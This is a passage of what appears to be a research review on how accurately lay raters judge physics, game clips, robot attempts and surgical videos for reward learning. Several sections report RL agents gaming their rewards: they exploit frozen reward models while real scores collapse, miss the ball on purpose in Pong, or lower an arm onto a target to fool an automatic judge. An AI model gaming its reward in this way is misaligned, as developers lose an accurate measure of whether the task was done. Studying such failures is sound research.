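Nobody can see weight directly, but a collision reveals which of two objects is heavier. Suppose a rolling ball hits a stationary ball slightly off-centre and both go off at an angle. Neither ball was moving sideways before the impact, so their sideways momentum must cancel out afterwards. This gives the ratio of their masses:

$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \frac{v_2 \sin\alpha_2}{v_1 \sin\alpha_1}$$

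Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rolling ball and the struck ball after the impact, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their angles from the original line of travel. In one collision that Gilden and Proffitt showed, the rolling ball came in at a speed of 10 units and bounced back at an angle of 118 degrees and a speed of 3.5. The struck ball left at 15 degrees and a speed of 7.2. The formula gives a mass ratio of 0.6, so the rolling ball was lighter.

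People relied on one of two rules of thumb instead of combining speed and angle in this way. One rule is that the ball moving faster after the collision is lighter, and the other is that a ball that bounces back is lighter than the ball it hit. The rules conflict in this collision because the rolling ball bounces back but the struck ball moves faster afterwards. The rolling ball is lighter, so only the second rule gives the right answer.

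Gilden and Proffitt showed 12 students 12 collisions between disks on a screen. The students moved a marker towards the disk that looked heavier, and moved it further if the difference in weight looked larger.

| What stood out after the collision | Correct about which ball was heavier |
|---|---|
| Neither speed nor angle | 77% |
| A large difference in speed | 83% |
| A bounce backwards | 83% |
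| Both, pointing to different balls | 62% |

When the rules conflicted, nobody compromised by rating the balls as equal. Most students gave fairly consistent ratings each time they saw the same collision, but they disagreed with one another about which ball was much heavier.

The difference in mass they saw also depended more on what stood out than on the actual masses. In the first two rows of the table, the rolling ball was 1.4 to 1.9 times as heavy as the other. On a scale up to 5, the average rating of the difference was 1.2 when nothing stood out and 2.1 when the speeds were very different. Gilden (1991), in *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, explains the speed rule as the idea that a ball that shoots away "got clobbered" and so must be light.

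In a separate experiment with 24 students, Gilden and Proffitt hid the rolling ball until the moment of impact in some of the collisions. Hiding the approach raised accuracy from 87% to 94% when the rolling ball was the heavier one, but lowered it from 60% to 42% when it was the lighter one. The speed rule gives the right answer only when the rolling ball is heavier, so students apparently relied on it more when the approach was hidden.

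The 42% is more worrying for a rating project than the 62% in the table. When raters split between two rules, the developer can at least see that they disagree, but adding more raters cannot correct a misleading rule that most of them share.

### A noisy simulation instead

Other psychologists think people understand physics better than this. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people run a rough mental simulation, much like the physics software in a video game. The simulation follows approximately correct laws but starts from an imprecise picture of the scene.

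Battaglia and colleagues tested this by asking 13 people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. Each person rated every tower six times. The researchers' computer model shifted the blocks at random, by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap. It repeated the simulation with different random shifts and averaged the share of blocks that fell.

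People's average ratings correlated 0.92 with this noisy model and 0.64 with an exact simulation. When the researchers converted the ratings into yes-or-no answers, people were correct about 66% of the time. They saw whether the tower fell after each rating, but they did not improve with practice. Ten new people who received no feedback gave very similar ratings.

People rated one delicately balanced tower as among the least stable, though it would have stayed up. The noisy model made the same mistake, because almost any slightly different tower would have fallen. The rating was a wrong prediction but a sensible warning about risk, and a rater who marks down a robot for nearly falling may be doing the same thing. Battaglia and colleagues point out that such close calls may be rare in everyday scenes, where things are usually clearly stable or clearly unstable, so 66% probably understates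 what people can do.

Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) applied similar reasoning to weight in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*. When a moving object hits a stationary one, people tend to think the moving object is heavier, even when it is lighter. Gilden and Proffitt report that in an earlier experiment by Todd and Warren, people correctly judged which object was heavier 90% of the time when the moving object had a third of the other's mass, 75% when it had half, and only 48% when it had two thirds.

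For a head-on collision between objects $a$ and $b$, the masses follow from the speeds before the impact ($u$) and after it ($v$):

$$\frac{m_a}{m_b} = \frac{u_b - v_b}{v_a - u_a}$$

Modest errors about speed can cause a large error about mass, even if the viewer knows the laws of motion perfectly. Suppose an object moving at 10 units hits a stationary object in a perfectly elastic collision, and the moving object has two thirds of the other's mass. It rebounds at 2 units, and the struck object leaves at 8. A viewer who saw the approach as 8 and mistook the slow rebound for a standstill would conclude that the masses were equal.

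In the model by Sanborn and colleagues, viewers favour the moving object because they interpret uncertain readings of speed using what Newton's laws allow. Random errors alone would not consistently favour that object. The model's viewers use Bayes' rule, which combines how well each possible collision fits what they saw with how likely that collision was beforehand. With the same settings, the model also matches people's judgments about whether one object caused another to move.

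*Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) describes the launching effect, in which people see one simple shape make another move by bumping into it. The psychologist Albert Michotte first studied it in the 1940s. A large gap between the shapes, or a long delay before the second one moves, destroys the impression. People are evidently good at noticing whether contact explains a movement, but worse at judging how much effect the contact had. Michotte found that the impression of launching was weaker when the struck object left faster than the first one had arrived, even though the impact had a greater effect in that case.

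### Where the two accounts still differ

If people judge motion by rules of thumb, they should fail when the correct answer requires combining properties, even with excellent video. If they run a noisy mental simulation, most errors should come from what they cannot see clearly, so a better view should help and mistakes should cluster around close calls. A developer would spend money on simpler questions under the first account and on better cameras under the second.

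A single rule of thumb has trouble explaining why people's ratings of ten-block towers match a noisy simulation so closely, but blurred vision cannot explain why people agree that a disk and a rim would tie. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that a mental simulation may simplify an object's shape and distribution of mass. A simulation that ignored where the mass was would make the same mistake about the wheel. But each added simplification makes a simulation harder to distinguish from a set of rules.

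The split over conflicting collisions is also hard to explain by noise alone. If everyone ran the same simulation with random errors, each person's answers should vary from one viewing to the next. Instead, most students gave the same answer each time, though that answer differed between students. Noise could still play a part if people also differ in what they assume about collisions.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* calls the difficulties real but dependent on context, and notes that people do worst with displays that give very little information. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes people's predictions as nearly optimal for most purposes. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a general ability to reason about physical events, but leaves open whether this ability relies on simulation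 or on rules broad enough to cover many situations.

The evidence on rotation and hidden distributions of mass favours the more pessimistic view. Viewers of the satellite animation saw the whole event and still accepted physically impossible outcomes.

### Judging a load from the body that lifts it

People get more information when they watch a person. In *The limits of visual mass perception*, Shim, Hecht and colleagues (2009) attached reflective tape to a lifter's joints and to a box, so that viewers saw only moving points of light. The 18 viewers first lifted a 15.9 kg box, then estimated the weight of boxes between 2.3 and 29.5 kg from the video. Their estimates correlated at 0.9 with the true weights, and the average error was 4 kg.

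When the researchers showed only the lights on the box, without the lifter, the correlation fell to 0.52. Most of the useful information was in the lifter's body. A person with a heavy load leans back and moves carefully, and other people know from experience what that feels like.

Small changes made viewers' estimates less accurate. In another experiment, 68 viewers watched lifts played at between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed. The box seemed lighter when the video was faster, and most viewers did not notice the change in speed. Their estimates also got worse when lifters of different strength performed the same task. Shim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people underestimated a 20 kg box by more than 5 kg when the lifters differed in size and sex. Viewers need a fairly accurate idea of a lifter's strength to judge the weight from the movement.

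### Having performed the movement oneself

Being able to perform a movement may also improve a person's judgment of it. An experiment by Pizzera, discussed in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, asked regional gymnastics judges to score videos of a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could perform the skill scored it more accurately than those who could not. Pizzera also used a questionnaire to record how long the judges had done gymnastics and how often they watched it. Ability, experience and time spent watching tend to go together, and the experiment did not assign judges to learn the skill, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of doing gymnastics from the effect of watching it.

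*Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes an experiment in which 35 judges scored videos of vaults. Those with a higher licence judged better and looked more at the gymnast's head and arms, while those who had performed vaults looked more at the legs. Experience of performing a movement may therefore direct attention differently from experience of judging it.

*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* compared figure-skating judges with skaters, using videos of the double axel. Everyone in both groups had experience of the jump, and the groups made errors of about the same size. This is consistent with the idea that performing the jump matters most, but the experiment could not test that directly because it included nobody without that experience.

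Judging experience also seems to matter. In *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, expert judges of aerobic gymnastics scored both the difficulty and the execution of routines more accurately than less experienced judges. The two groups also differed in age, and the paper warns against concluding that experience caused the difference in accuracy.

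These findings are modest evidence that having made a movement helps a rater judge it. Raters have no experience of walking on four motorised legs. With a humanoid robot, their own experience of walking may mislead as well as help, because a gait that would strain a human knee may suit the robot's motors.

### What this suggests for robot clips

None of these experiments tested judgments of robots, so the predictions in the table are inferences.

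| Question about the clip | What the rater has to work out | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the gripper reach the cup? | One position | Easy |
| Did the arm push the cup? | Contact, and whether the cup moved at once | Easy from a good angle |
| Which robot turned faster? | One speed | Fairly easy |
| Was the robot close to falling? | Position, rotation and distribution of mass together | Hard, except in obvious cases |
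| Was a motor under strain? | Forces and distances that the video may not show | Very hard |
| Was the load heavy for this robot? | The load and the robot's strength | Very hard |

Raters can easily judge whether two things are touching only if the camera shows depth. Otherwise they may mistake a hand in front of a ball for one that is holding it, as raters have before.

Raters will probably judge a stationary robot's balance roughly as people judge the balance of towers. They are likely to notice a pronounced lean, misjudge close cases, and mark down a robot that looks unstable even if its controller can keep it upright. A moving robot is harder to judge because its rotation also matters, and a heavy battery may be hidden inside the body.

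Torque is even harder to judge, because a joint can be under great strain when nothing moves. An arm holding a 2 kg object 60 cm from its shoulder needs about 12 newton-metres of torque at that joint for the object alone. At 15 cm it needs about 3, though the arm looks equally still in both cases.

A rater judging the weight of a robot's load cannot rely on the signs of effort that a human lifter shows, and probably does not know how strong the robot is. Speeding up the clip may also make the load look lighter.

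When two cues conflict, as when a robot walks quickly but wobbles, some raters may score it on speed and others on steadiness. The average would then be a middling score that hardly any of them gave.

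## Robots and games: what untrained raters judge well and badly

The experiments with balls, wheels and boxes suggest that untrained raters should judge a robot's position or speed well and the forces inside it badly. Tests with robots and games support the prediction about position and speed. They provide little evidence about forces, because researchers have mostly asked raters about things that a video shows. The game experiments also showed that raters give credit for whatever looks like progress, a habit that the experiments with balls and wheels could not reveal. This habit produces a good agent in one game and a useless one in another.

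### Choosing between two short clips

Christiano and colleagues tested how useful their contractors' answers were by training some agents on those answers and others on answers from a scripted rater that used the task's true reward. They then compared how much true reward the two groups of agents earned.

People answered 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one. Contractors who did not know the simulated robots judged six of the tasks. Because time was short, one of the researchers judged the other two, an arm reaching for a target and a running robot called Cheetah.

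Untrained people should find these questions easy, because the contractors' written guide asked mainly how far, how fast or how high part of a robot moved, and the researchers had dropped the penalty on torque, which raters cannot see. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, people's answers produced a better agent than scripted answers did. The guide asked raters to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright. The scripted reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less.

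The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, after playing the game for five minutes. In most games, their answers trained the agent about as well as the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse. Often the human answers worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones, 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at an uneven pace, which led to too many answers about similar situations.

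In *Qbert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game confused the raters. They had noticed that people need time to work out what is happening in any clip, and that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent trained on raters' feedback beat one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score. The score rewards passing other cars, but an agent that starts by driving at random hardly ever passes one, so it has little to learn from. Raters gave credit for getting closer to passing.

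The results for human raters come from one training run per task, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs. Agents trained this way vary a good deal from run to run, so a small difference in one game means little.

### How much a wrong answer costs

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested a different learning algorithm on nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The raters were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and the researchers told them to judge only what they could see happen.

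Human answers beat scripted ones in one game, *Beamrider*. They did about as well in most of the others and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong.

A rough calculation shows what that error rate should cost. Suppose a perfect rater would prefer one kind of behaviour to another in a share $0.5 + d$ of comparisons, where $d$ is small. If a rater accidentally reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the preferred share becomes

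$$0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d$$

An error rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the lean that the reward model has to detect by $1-2\varepsilon$, but leaves the random variation in the answers about the same. Detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many answers, so $n$ answers with mistakes are about as useful as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,n$ answers without them. At a 5% error rate, 5,500 answers are about as useful as 4,460 perfect ones, and at 10%, about as useful as 3,520.

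The second figure is close to 3,300, the number of scripted answers that often trained agents as well as the 2017 contractors' answers did. If those contractors made mistakes about as often, ordinary slips could explain most of their shortfall. Such slips would mean that the agent needed more answers, but they wouldn't change what it eventually learned.

### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* is less forgiving

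Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by making scripted raters give wrong answers at various rates. At the error rates they had seen in people, the mistakes made little difference in most games but did serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a maze of rooms and earns points only occasionally, for example by reaching a key.

When points are rare, most pairs of clips are ties because neither clip includes any scoring. In the hypothetical example below, a rater judges 1,000 pairs and gets 5% of them wrong, either by choosing one of the clips when the pair is a true tie or by choosing the worse clip when it isn't. The shares of ties are invented for illustration.

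| | Points are common | Points are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a real difference | 600 | 20 |
| True ties | 400 | 980 |
| Correct preferences the learner receives | 570 | 19 |
| Wrong preferences the learner receives | 50 | 50 |

The rater makes 50 mistakes in each game, alongside more than 550 correct preferences in the first and fewer than 25 in the second. Accidental mistakes would cancel out over enough comparisons, but at the second game's rate, 6,800 comparisons contain only about 130 correct preferences to cover every room of the maze. The reward model can easily learn to give a high reward for standing in a worthless corner.

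An agent trained on a reward model learns to exploit the model's errors. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other exploration-heavy games, *Hero* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They learned behaviour that the reward model scored very highly while their actual game scores collapsed. The problem lasted only when the reward model was frozen, because raters who are still giving feedback can mark down a new trick as soon as it starts to appear in the clips.

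In *Enduro*, at the other extreme, the car earns points continuously according to its speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by a single point. The reward model failed to match many of the scripted rater's answers about such pairs and scored worst of the nine on the usual measure of fit. The agent still learned to play well because the reward model had captured the events that matter, such as crashes. Wrong answers do little harm in a game like this because most concern differences that hardly affect how the agent should play.

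*Qbert* falls between the tasks that untrained raters judge well and those they judge badly. The reward model trained on human feedback could not distinguish colouring one cube from colouring two in a short clip, but its total predicted reward over 1,000 steps tracked the real score well.

A developer can estimate in advance how much rater error is acceptable for a task by counting how many pairs in a sample show a difference that matters. If only a few in a hundred do, a 5% error rate is high.

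### When raters reward the wrong kind of progress

Accidental mistakes explain only part of the trouble in *Montezuma's Revenge* and none of it in *Pong* or *Breakout*, where the raters wanted something different from what the score measures.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raters marked the agent down for dying, although the game doesn't deduct points for it. The agent learned to do very little, which kept it alive but made it unlikely to find keys. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. Ibarz and colleagues found that this sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball on purpose, because the game then restarted with an easy shot.

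Both judgments are reasonable. Someone who sees 1.7 seconds of a character falling to its death, without knowing what came before or after, will call that bad play, and hitting the ball is necessary for winning. But the raters were judging a step towards the goal, and the agent learned to perform that step rather than reach the goal.

The same habit of crediting partial progress had helped in *Enduro*, where getting closer to another car nearly always leads to passing it. In a maze, visible progress often doesn't lead to the goal. The contractors tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Recordings of an expert player guided exploration much better than the raters did.

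More raters would not help here, because their answers lean the same way. The raters also may not have been wrong about *Montezuma's Revenge*. The experiment can show only that their judgments differ from the game's score. If a developer wanted an agent that explores carefully, the penalty for dying might be right and the score might be a poor description of the goal.

Developers can also blame raters for problems the raters did not cause. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, agents never learned to come up for air. Agents trained on scripted answers had the same fault, so it did not depend on raters mistaking surfacing for wasted time. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by staying down and shooting.

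### Crowd workers against scripted raters

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected such comparisons on a larger scale, from about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45 in a wide range of occupations. None had experience of robotics or reinforcement learning research. For each task, the workers read a description and the standards for judging it, and saw five examples with the researchers' answers and explanations. The researchers mixed in clips they had already judged and threw out answers from workers who did badly on them. They also checked answers as they came in and rewrote the task description when they noticed a common misunderstanding.

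The agents in this experiment learned only from recordings of earlier play. For each of five Atari games, workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips. The table gives the average game score over three training runs, with the spread between runs.

| Game | Trained on the real score | Trained on scripted answers | Trained on crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
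| *Breakout* | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| *Enduro* | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| *Pong* | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| *Qbert* | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan and colleagues report that crowd answers consistently did better than scripted ones. The averages support this, but in *Boxing*, *Enduro* and *Pong* the lead is much smaller than the spread between runs. The difference is clear only in *Breakout* and *Qbert*, two of the games in which human raters had done badly before.

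Untrained people can evidently judge more than the earlier failures suggested. Yuan and colleagues think that people notice details of play that a simple sum of points leaves out. They also describe scripted raters as shortsighted, which fits the brick-wall example of Knox and colleagues. A script that adds up the points inside a clip does not distinguish a ball heading for the last bricks from one about to be lost.

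Beating the scripted rater on *Breakout* is also not much of an achievement, because scripted answers produced a score of only 3 here. They produced about 20 in the 2017 experiment and about 100 in one of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. The scripted rater follows much the same rule each time, so most of the difference must come from the number of comparisons and the way the agent learns.

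This kind of evidence is indirect, as the simulated robot experiments in *Uni-RLHF* show. Yuan and colleagues trained walking and running robots with several learning algorithms and two reward model designs. The scores below are for one of those algorithms, averaged over nine sets of recordings, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Reward model | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|
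| Simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Transformer, which can weigh moments in a clip differently | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The scripted rater looks far better than the crowd with the simple network but worse with the transformer, even though the answers are the same in both rows. With another algorithm and the simple network, crowd and scripted answers scored almost the same, at 73.3 and 73.7. Judging raters by how well the trained agent performs therefore partly measures the training method.

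### Lay raters and experts on the same clips

Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving lay raters and experts the same clips from one task, in which a simulated car turns left across traffic. The experts were the researchers, who judged 300 clips and treated their own answers as correct. Crowd workers then judged 100 clips under each of three conditions: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Accuracy rose at each step, and in the last condition the workers agreed with the researchers 98% of the time.

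This is the highest figure in any of these studies, but it partly reflects how the workers were filtered and taught. The filter removes workers who disagree with the researchers on the test clips, so those who remain are bound to agree with them more. The examples also taught workers the researchers' standard. The result shows that ordinary people can learn to apply that standard to a left turn, but not that they would have arrived at it unaided or that the researchers were right.

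Turning left is also familiar to most adults, who have seen it many times from a car or the pavement. The results suggest that this familiarity helped. Over three driving tasks, cars trained on crowd answers succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for scripted answers and 70% for a reward the researchers had carefully written from eight factors. On the left turn, cars trained on crowd answers succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted answers. The crowd-trained cars also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

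The driving result suggests that raters without robotics training are at only a small disadvantage when they know the activity and someone has explained the standard. But the 98% in that result was for a left turn, which is no reason to expect 98% for a four-legged robot.

### Whether the task was achieved

Much of the recent work concerns robot arms that handle household objects. Many of these robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers need to know whether each attempt succeeded, which is about the simplest thing to ask a rater.

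In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of 6,500 attempts at 65 short kitchen tasks in a simulator, such as closing a blender or putting a mug under a coffee machine. An annotator with relevant experience judged each attempt from the instruction, pictures of the scene beforehand, and pictures of the last second from three cameras. The annotator followed a fixed rule for what counted as finished and could watch the full recording in doubtful cases. A second annotator, whose background the paper does not give, rejudged 1,000 of the attempts and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them.

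The figure shows how consistent judgments can be when raters have several camera views and a clear rule, but it does not come from lay raters. Most of the tasks need no knowledge of robots, and a lay rater could probably do nearly as well with the same materials.

People were much better at judging whether a robot had completed its task than the simulator's checks, which matched the human judgments on only 69.1% of attempts. The checks are short programs that test part of the task, such as whether a mug is near the coffee machine and the gripper has moved away. One check passed a mug that was lying on its side. Another passed a blender whose lid touched the jug without covering the opening. In a third case, the robot was supposed to turn down the heat under a kettle but turned it up, and the check passed the attempt because the knob was still within the low range.

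The kettle example also shows that even judging an outcome can depend on what the rater sees. Raters can't tell from the final position whether the heat went up or down, so a developer who shows them only the end of the clip leaves them unable to answer an otherwise easy question.

Errors in the simulator's checks changed how the robots' control programs ranked. Lyu and colleagues tested four programs and found 8,677 attempts on which the simulator's checks disagreed with *PROVE*, their automatic judge. Annotators who watched the recordings without knowing either verdict sided with *PROVE* in 95.4% of the cases. One program fell from second place to last, with a success rate of 70% by the simulator's checks and 40% by *PROVE*.

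*PROVE* uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text, to judge whether an attempt succeeded. The model writes down the conditions for success before it sees how the attempt ended, then checks them against the final pictures. Its verdicts matched the main annotator's on 96.8% of the 6,500 attempts, about as often as a second person's did. Most of its errors were about whether an appliance had switched on or whether an almost closed door was shut. A person would also find these hard to judge from the final pictures alone.

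A scripted rater was a fair standard for the games because the score defines success. In a kitchen task, a programmed check only approximates success, and a person who looks at the result usually judges it more accurately. A developer who tests lay raters against such checks may therefore reject raters whose judgments are correct.

### Which attempt was better

Two robots can both put a cup on a plate, one in a single smooth movement and the other after dropping it twice. Comparing them means judging how well each robot carried out the task. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to watch pairs of robot videos and choose the better performance, considering smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. The annotators did not know which program controlled which robot, and they could not declare a tie.

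Three annotators judged 200 pairs from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 200 from simulated copies of seven real tabletop tasks. All three made the same choice on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the others. The instructions begin by telling the annotators that they are experts in comparing robots, but the paper does not state their actual background.

These judgments also partly reflect whether the robots succeeded, not just how well they executed the task. About a third of the pairs compared a successful attempt with a failed one, and raters could often judge those by the outcome alone. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those pairs, they were unanimous on only 68% to 70% of the pairs in which both robots succeeded or both failed.

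Some of the disagreement may have come from the rule against ties. When two performances are equally good, annotators have to guess, and three people who guess will all agree only a quarter of the time. If 27% to 29% of the pairs were toss-ups and the annotators agreed perfectly on the rest, the percentages would be the same. The annotators may instead have seen the same things and weighed them differently. Allowing ties or asking for reasons would help distinguish these explanations, which can't be done from the percentages alone.

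Expert raters can also be fairly consistent when they judge execution. *Eval-Actions* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.88 among ten experts, which is good on Koo and Li's scale. But if that figure is the reliability of the ten experts' average rating, a single expert's reliability is about 0.42, which is poor on the same scale.

Raters who agree with one another may still disagree with the developer's score if they value something it does not count. In some comparisons in *Residual Reward Models*, most of the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring robot when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy.

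### Ranking robots with a crowd

*RobotArena ∞* used lay raters for the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared videos of six robot control programs in 70 simulated scenes. To take part, they had to judge at least eight of ten practice pairs correctly. The researchers had chosen practice pairs with obvious differences, so the quiz tested whether workers paid attention and understood the instructions more than whether they could judge close cases.

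The workers made 8,749 comparisons and described in writing what each robot had done. The researchers give no figures for how much the written reasons improved accuracy or how much the workers agreed with each other.

They do report a ranking of the six programs, and an automatic judge based on a vision-language model produced the same order. Such agreement is easier to reach than it sounds. Six programs make 15 possible pairings, so each pairing received about 580 comparisons on average, enough that chance alone shifts the share preferring one program by only about two percentage points. A crowd can therefore put the programs in a stable order even if many individual answers are poor, provided that the errors are random and the programs differ enough.

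Robot programs often differ greatly in how frequently they succeed. In *R2S-Eval*, average success rates on the real robot ranged from 2% for the worst program to 66% for the best. *R2S-Eval* also used vision-language models to compare the execution of the same programs in simulation, and the resulting ranking almost matched the ranking by success rate. A ranking from overall preferences may therefore contain little information about how the robots did the job, because raters will usually prefer the robot that succeeded.

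Execution matters more when success rates are close, or when a success was luck. *RobotArena ∞* describes a program that scored well with the automatic judge in one group of scenes by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be. A rater asked only about the outcome has to give it credit, but one asked how the robot went about the task might notice that it was not aiming at anything.

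### Comparing the figures

It is tempting to line up these results and conclude that people are 95% reliable on outcomes and 80% reliable on execution. The percentages measure different things, though, and some of the gap comes from the arithmetic. Three people are less likely to be unanimous than two people are to match. When three raters choose between two clips and split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees. If the share of unanimous answers is $u$, the chance that two of the raters match is therefore

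$$u + \frac{1-u}{3}$$

This turns 78.5% into 85.7% and 80.0% into 86.7%.

| Study | Raters | Question | Reported result | Chance that two raters match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | One experienced annotator and one of unstated background | Did the robot do the task? | Same answer on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts | 95.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, LIBERO tasks | Three annotators of unstated background | Which attempt was better? | Unanimous on 78.5% of 200 pairs | 85.7% |
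| Wang and colleagues, tabletop tasks | The same three annotators | Which attempt was better? | Unanimous on 80.0% of 200 pairs | 86.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Filtered crowd workers and the researchers | Which left turn was better? | Workers matched the researchers 98% of the time | Not comparable, because of the filter |
| *RobotArena ∞* | Crowd workers who passed a quiz | Which attempt was better? | A ranking of six programs | Not reported |

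Correcting for chance agreement further widens the gap between judging success and choosing between two videos. If both annotators in *PROVE* called about 58% of attempts successful, as the main annotator did over the full set, they would agree by chance about 51% of the time, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.91. For choices between two videos, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.71 to 0.73.

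People probably agree more about outcomes than about execution, but these studies can't show how much more because they used different robots, camera views, raters and rules. Raters in one study could watch a full replay in doubtful cases, while those in another had to choose even between equals. A better test would ask the same people to judge both outcome and execution in the same clips, and include raters with and without training.

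Such a test should also compare raters' answers about force with measurements. The annotators in *R2S-Eval* had to consider whether a robot used too much or too little force, but they could rely only on visible signs such as slipping or wobbling. Three people may all approve of a grip that looks steady when a force sensor in the gripper would show that it is close to crushing the cup.

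## Surgery, medicine and other specialist work: lay ratings against expert ratings

Surgical researchers have many times shown the same clips to people with and without training, which robot researchers have seldom done. Cameras already record keyhole and robot-assisted operations, and hospitals need someone to judge their trainees. A surgeon steers the instruments even when a robot holds them, so the raters are judging a person's skill. Otherwise, the lay raters are in much the same position as Christiano and colleagues' contractors, because they watch short clips of a job they have never learned, done with tools they have never handled.

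### How a crowd scores an operation

In most of these studies, researchers cut a recording into clips lasting from under a minute to about ten minutes and remove anything that identifies the surgeon or the patient. They send the clips to lay raters, often through a company called C-SATS, which has recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and shown them a brief training video. Typically 30 to 50 workers score each clip on a general skill scale, and the researchers compare their average score with the average from a few surgeons.

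The usual scales are GOALS, for keyhole surgery, and GEARS, for robot-assisted surgery. A rater gives one to five points each for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and a few similar qualities. Neither scale measures whether the surgeon performed the right step, so the same form works for any operation.

In *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skills*, seven experts and 50 crowd workers scored each video of a surgeon closing a pig's bladder with a robot. The workers earned $0.75 per survey, so 50 ratings of a video cost $37.50. In *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016), 680 lay reviewers produced 2,990 ratings in 38 hours, while 25 surgeons took 15 days to produce 351.

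### Encouraging early results

*Crowdsourcing in health and medical research* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies published up to September 2019. In 16 of the 17 studies it found on surgical skill, the crowd's evaluations were effective compared with those of experts. By then the American Urological Association, the insurer BlueCross BlueShield and more than twenty major medical centres were routinely using crowds to evaluate surgeons.

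Wang, Han and colleagues graded this evidence as low quality. The studies were observational and measured success in such different ways that the reviewers could combine only two. Those two showed no significant difference between crowd and expert scores (p = 0.29), but two studies can easily miss a real difference. Many early studies also used material that was easy to judge. Olsen and colleagues point out that researchers often compared complete beginners with experts on basic exercises, such as moving pegs with keyhole instruments, where almost anyone could tell the two groups apart.

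Ghani and colleagues set a harder task, using 76 clips of real prostate removals by 12 practising surgeons. Scores from crowd raters and surgeon raters still correlated at 0.78 for general skill, and at 0.74 for stitching the bladder back to the urethra, which was scored on a scale made for that step. The two groups of raters consistently agreed on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons.

The crowd's scores were much closer together than the peers' scores, however, and correlation does not measure that difference. Peers gave the 12 surgeons general scores from 15.8 to 21.7, while the crowd gave them scores from 19.2 to 20.9. A hospital with a pass mark of 18 would fail at least one surgeon on the peers' scores but none on the crowd's.

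Paley, Grove and colleagues found a similar result for cataract surgery in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery*. Five experts and more than 300 crowd workers scored 50 videos by surgeons ranging from first-year trainees to senior doctors. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.865, but the crowd consistently scored trainees too high, especially the newest.

Paley and colleagues also looked at how long each operation took. Duration alone correlated with the experts' scores at −0.927, so longer operations tended to score lower. Squaring the correlations shows that duration accounted for about 86% of the variation in the experts' scores, and the crowd's ratings for about 75%. A formula that used both accounted for 92%, and for 80% when the researchers applied it to 28 further videos. The crowd's ratings therefore added only a little to what duration already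 predicted. Before paying for lay ratings, a developer could check whether a simple measurement such as time taken already predicts most of the variation in expert scores.

### Two harder tests

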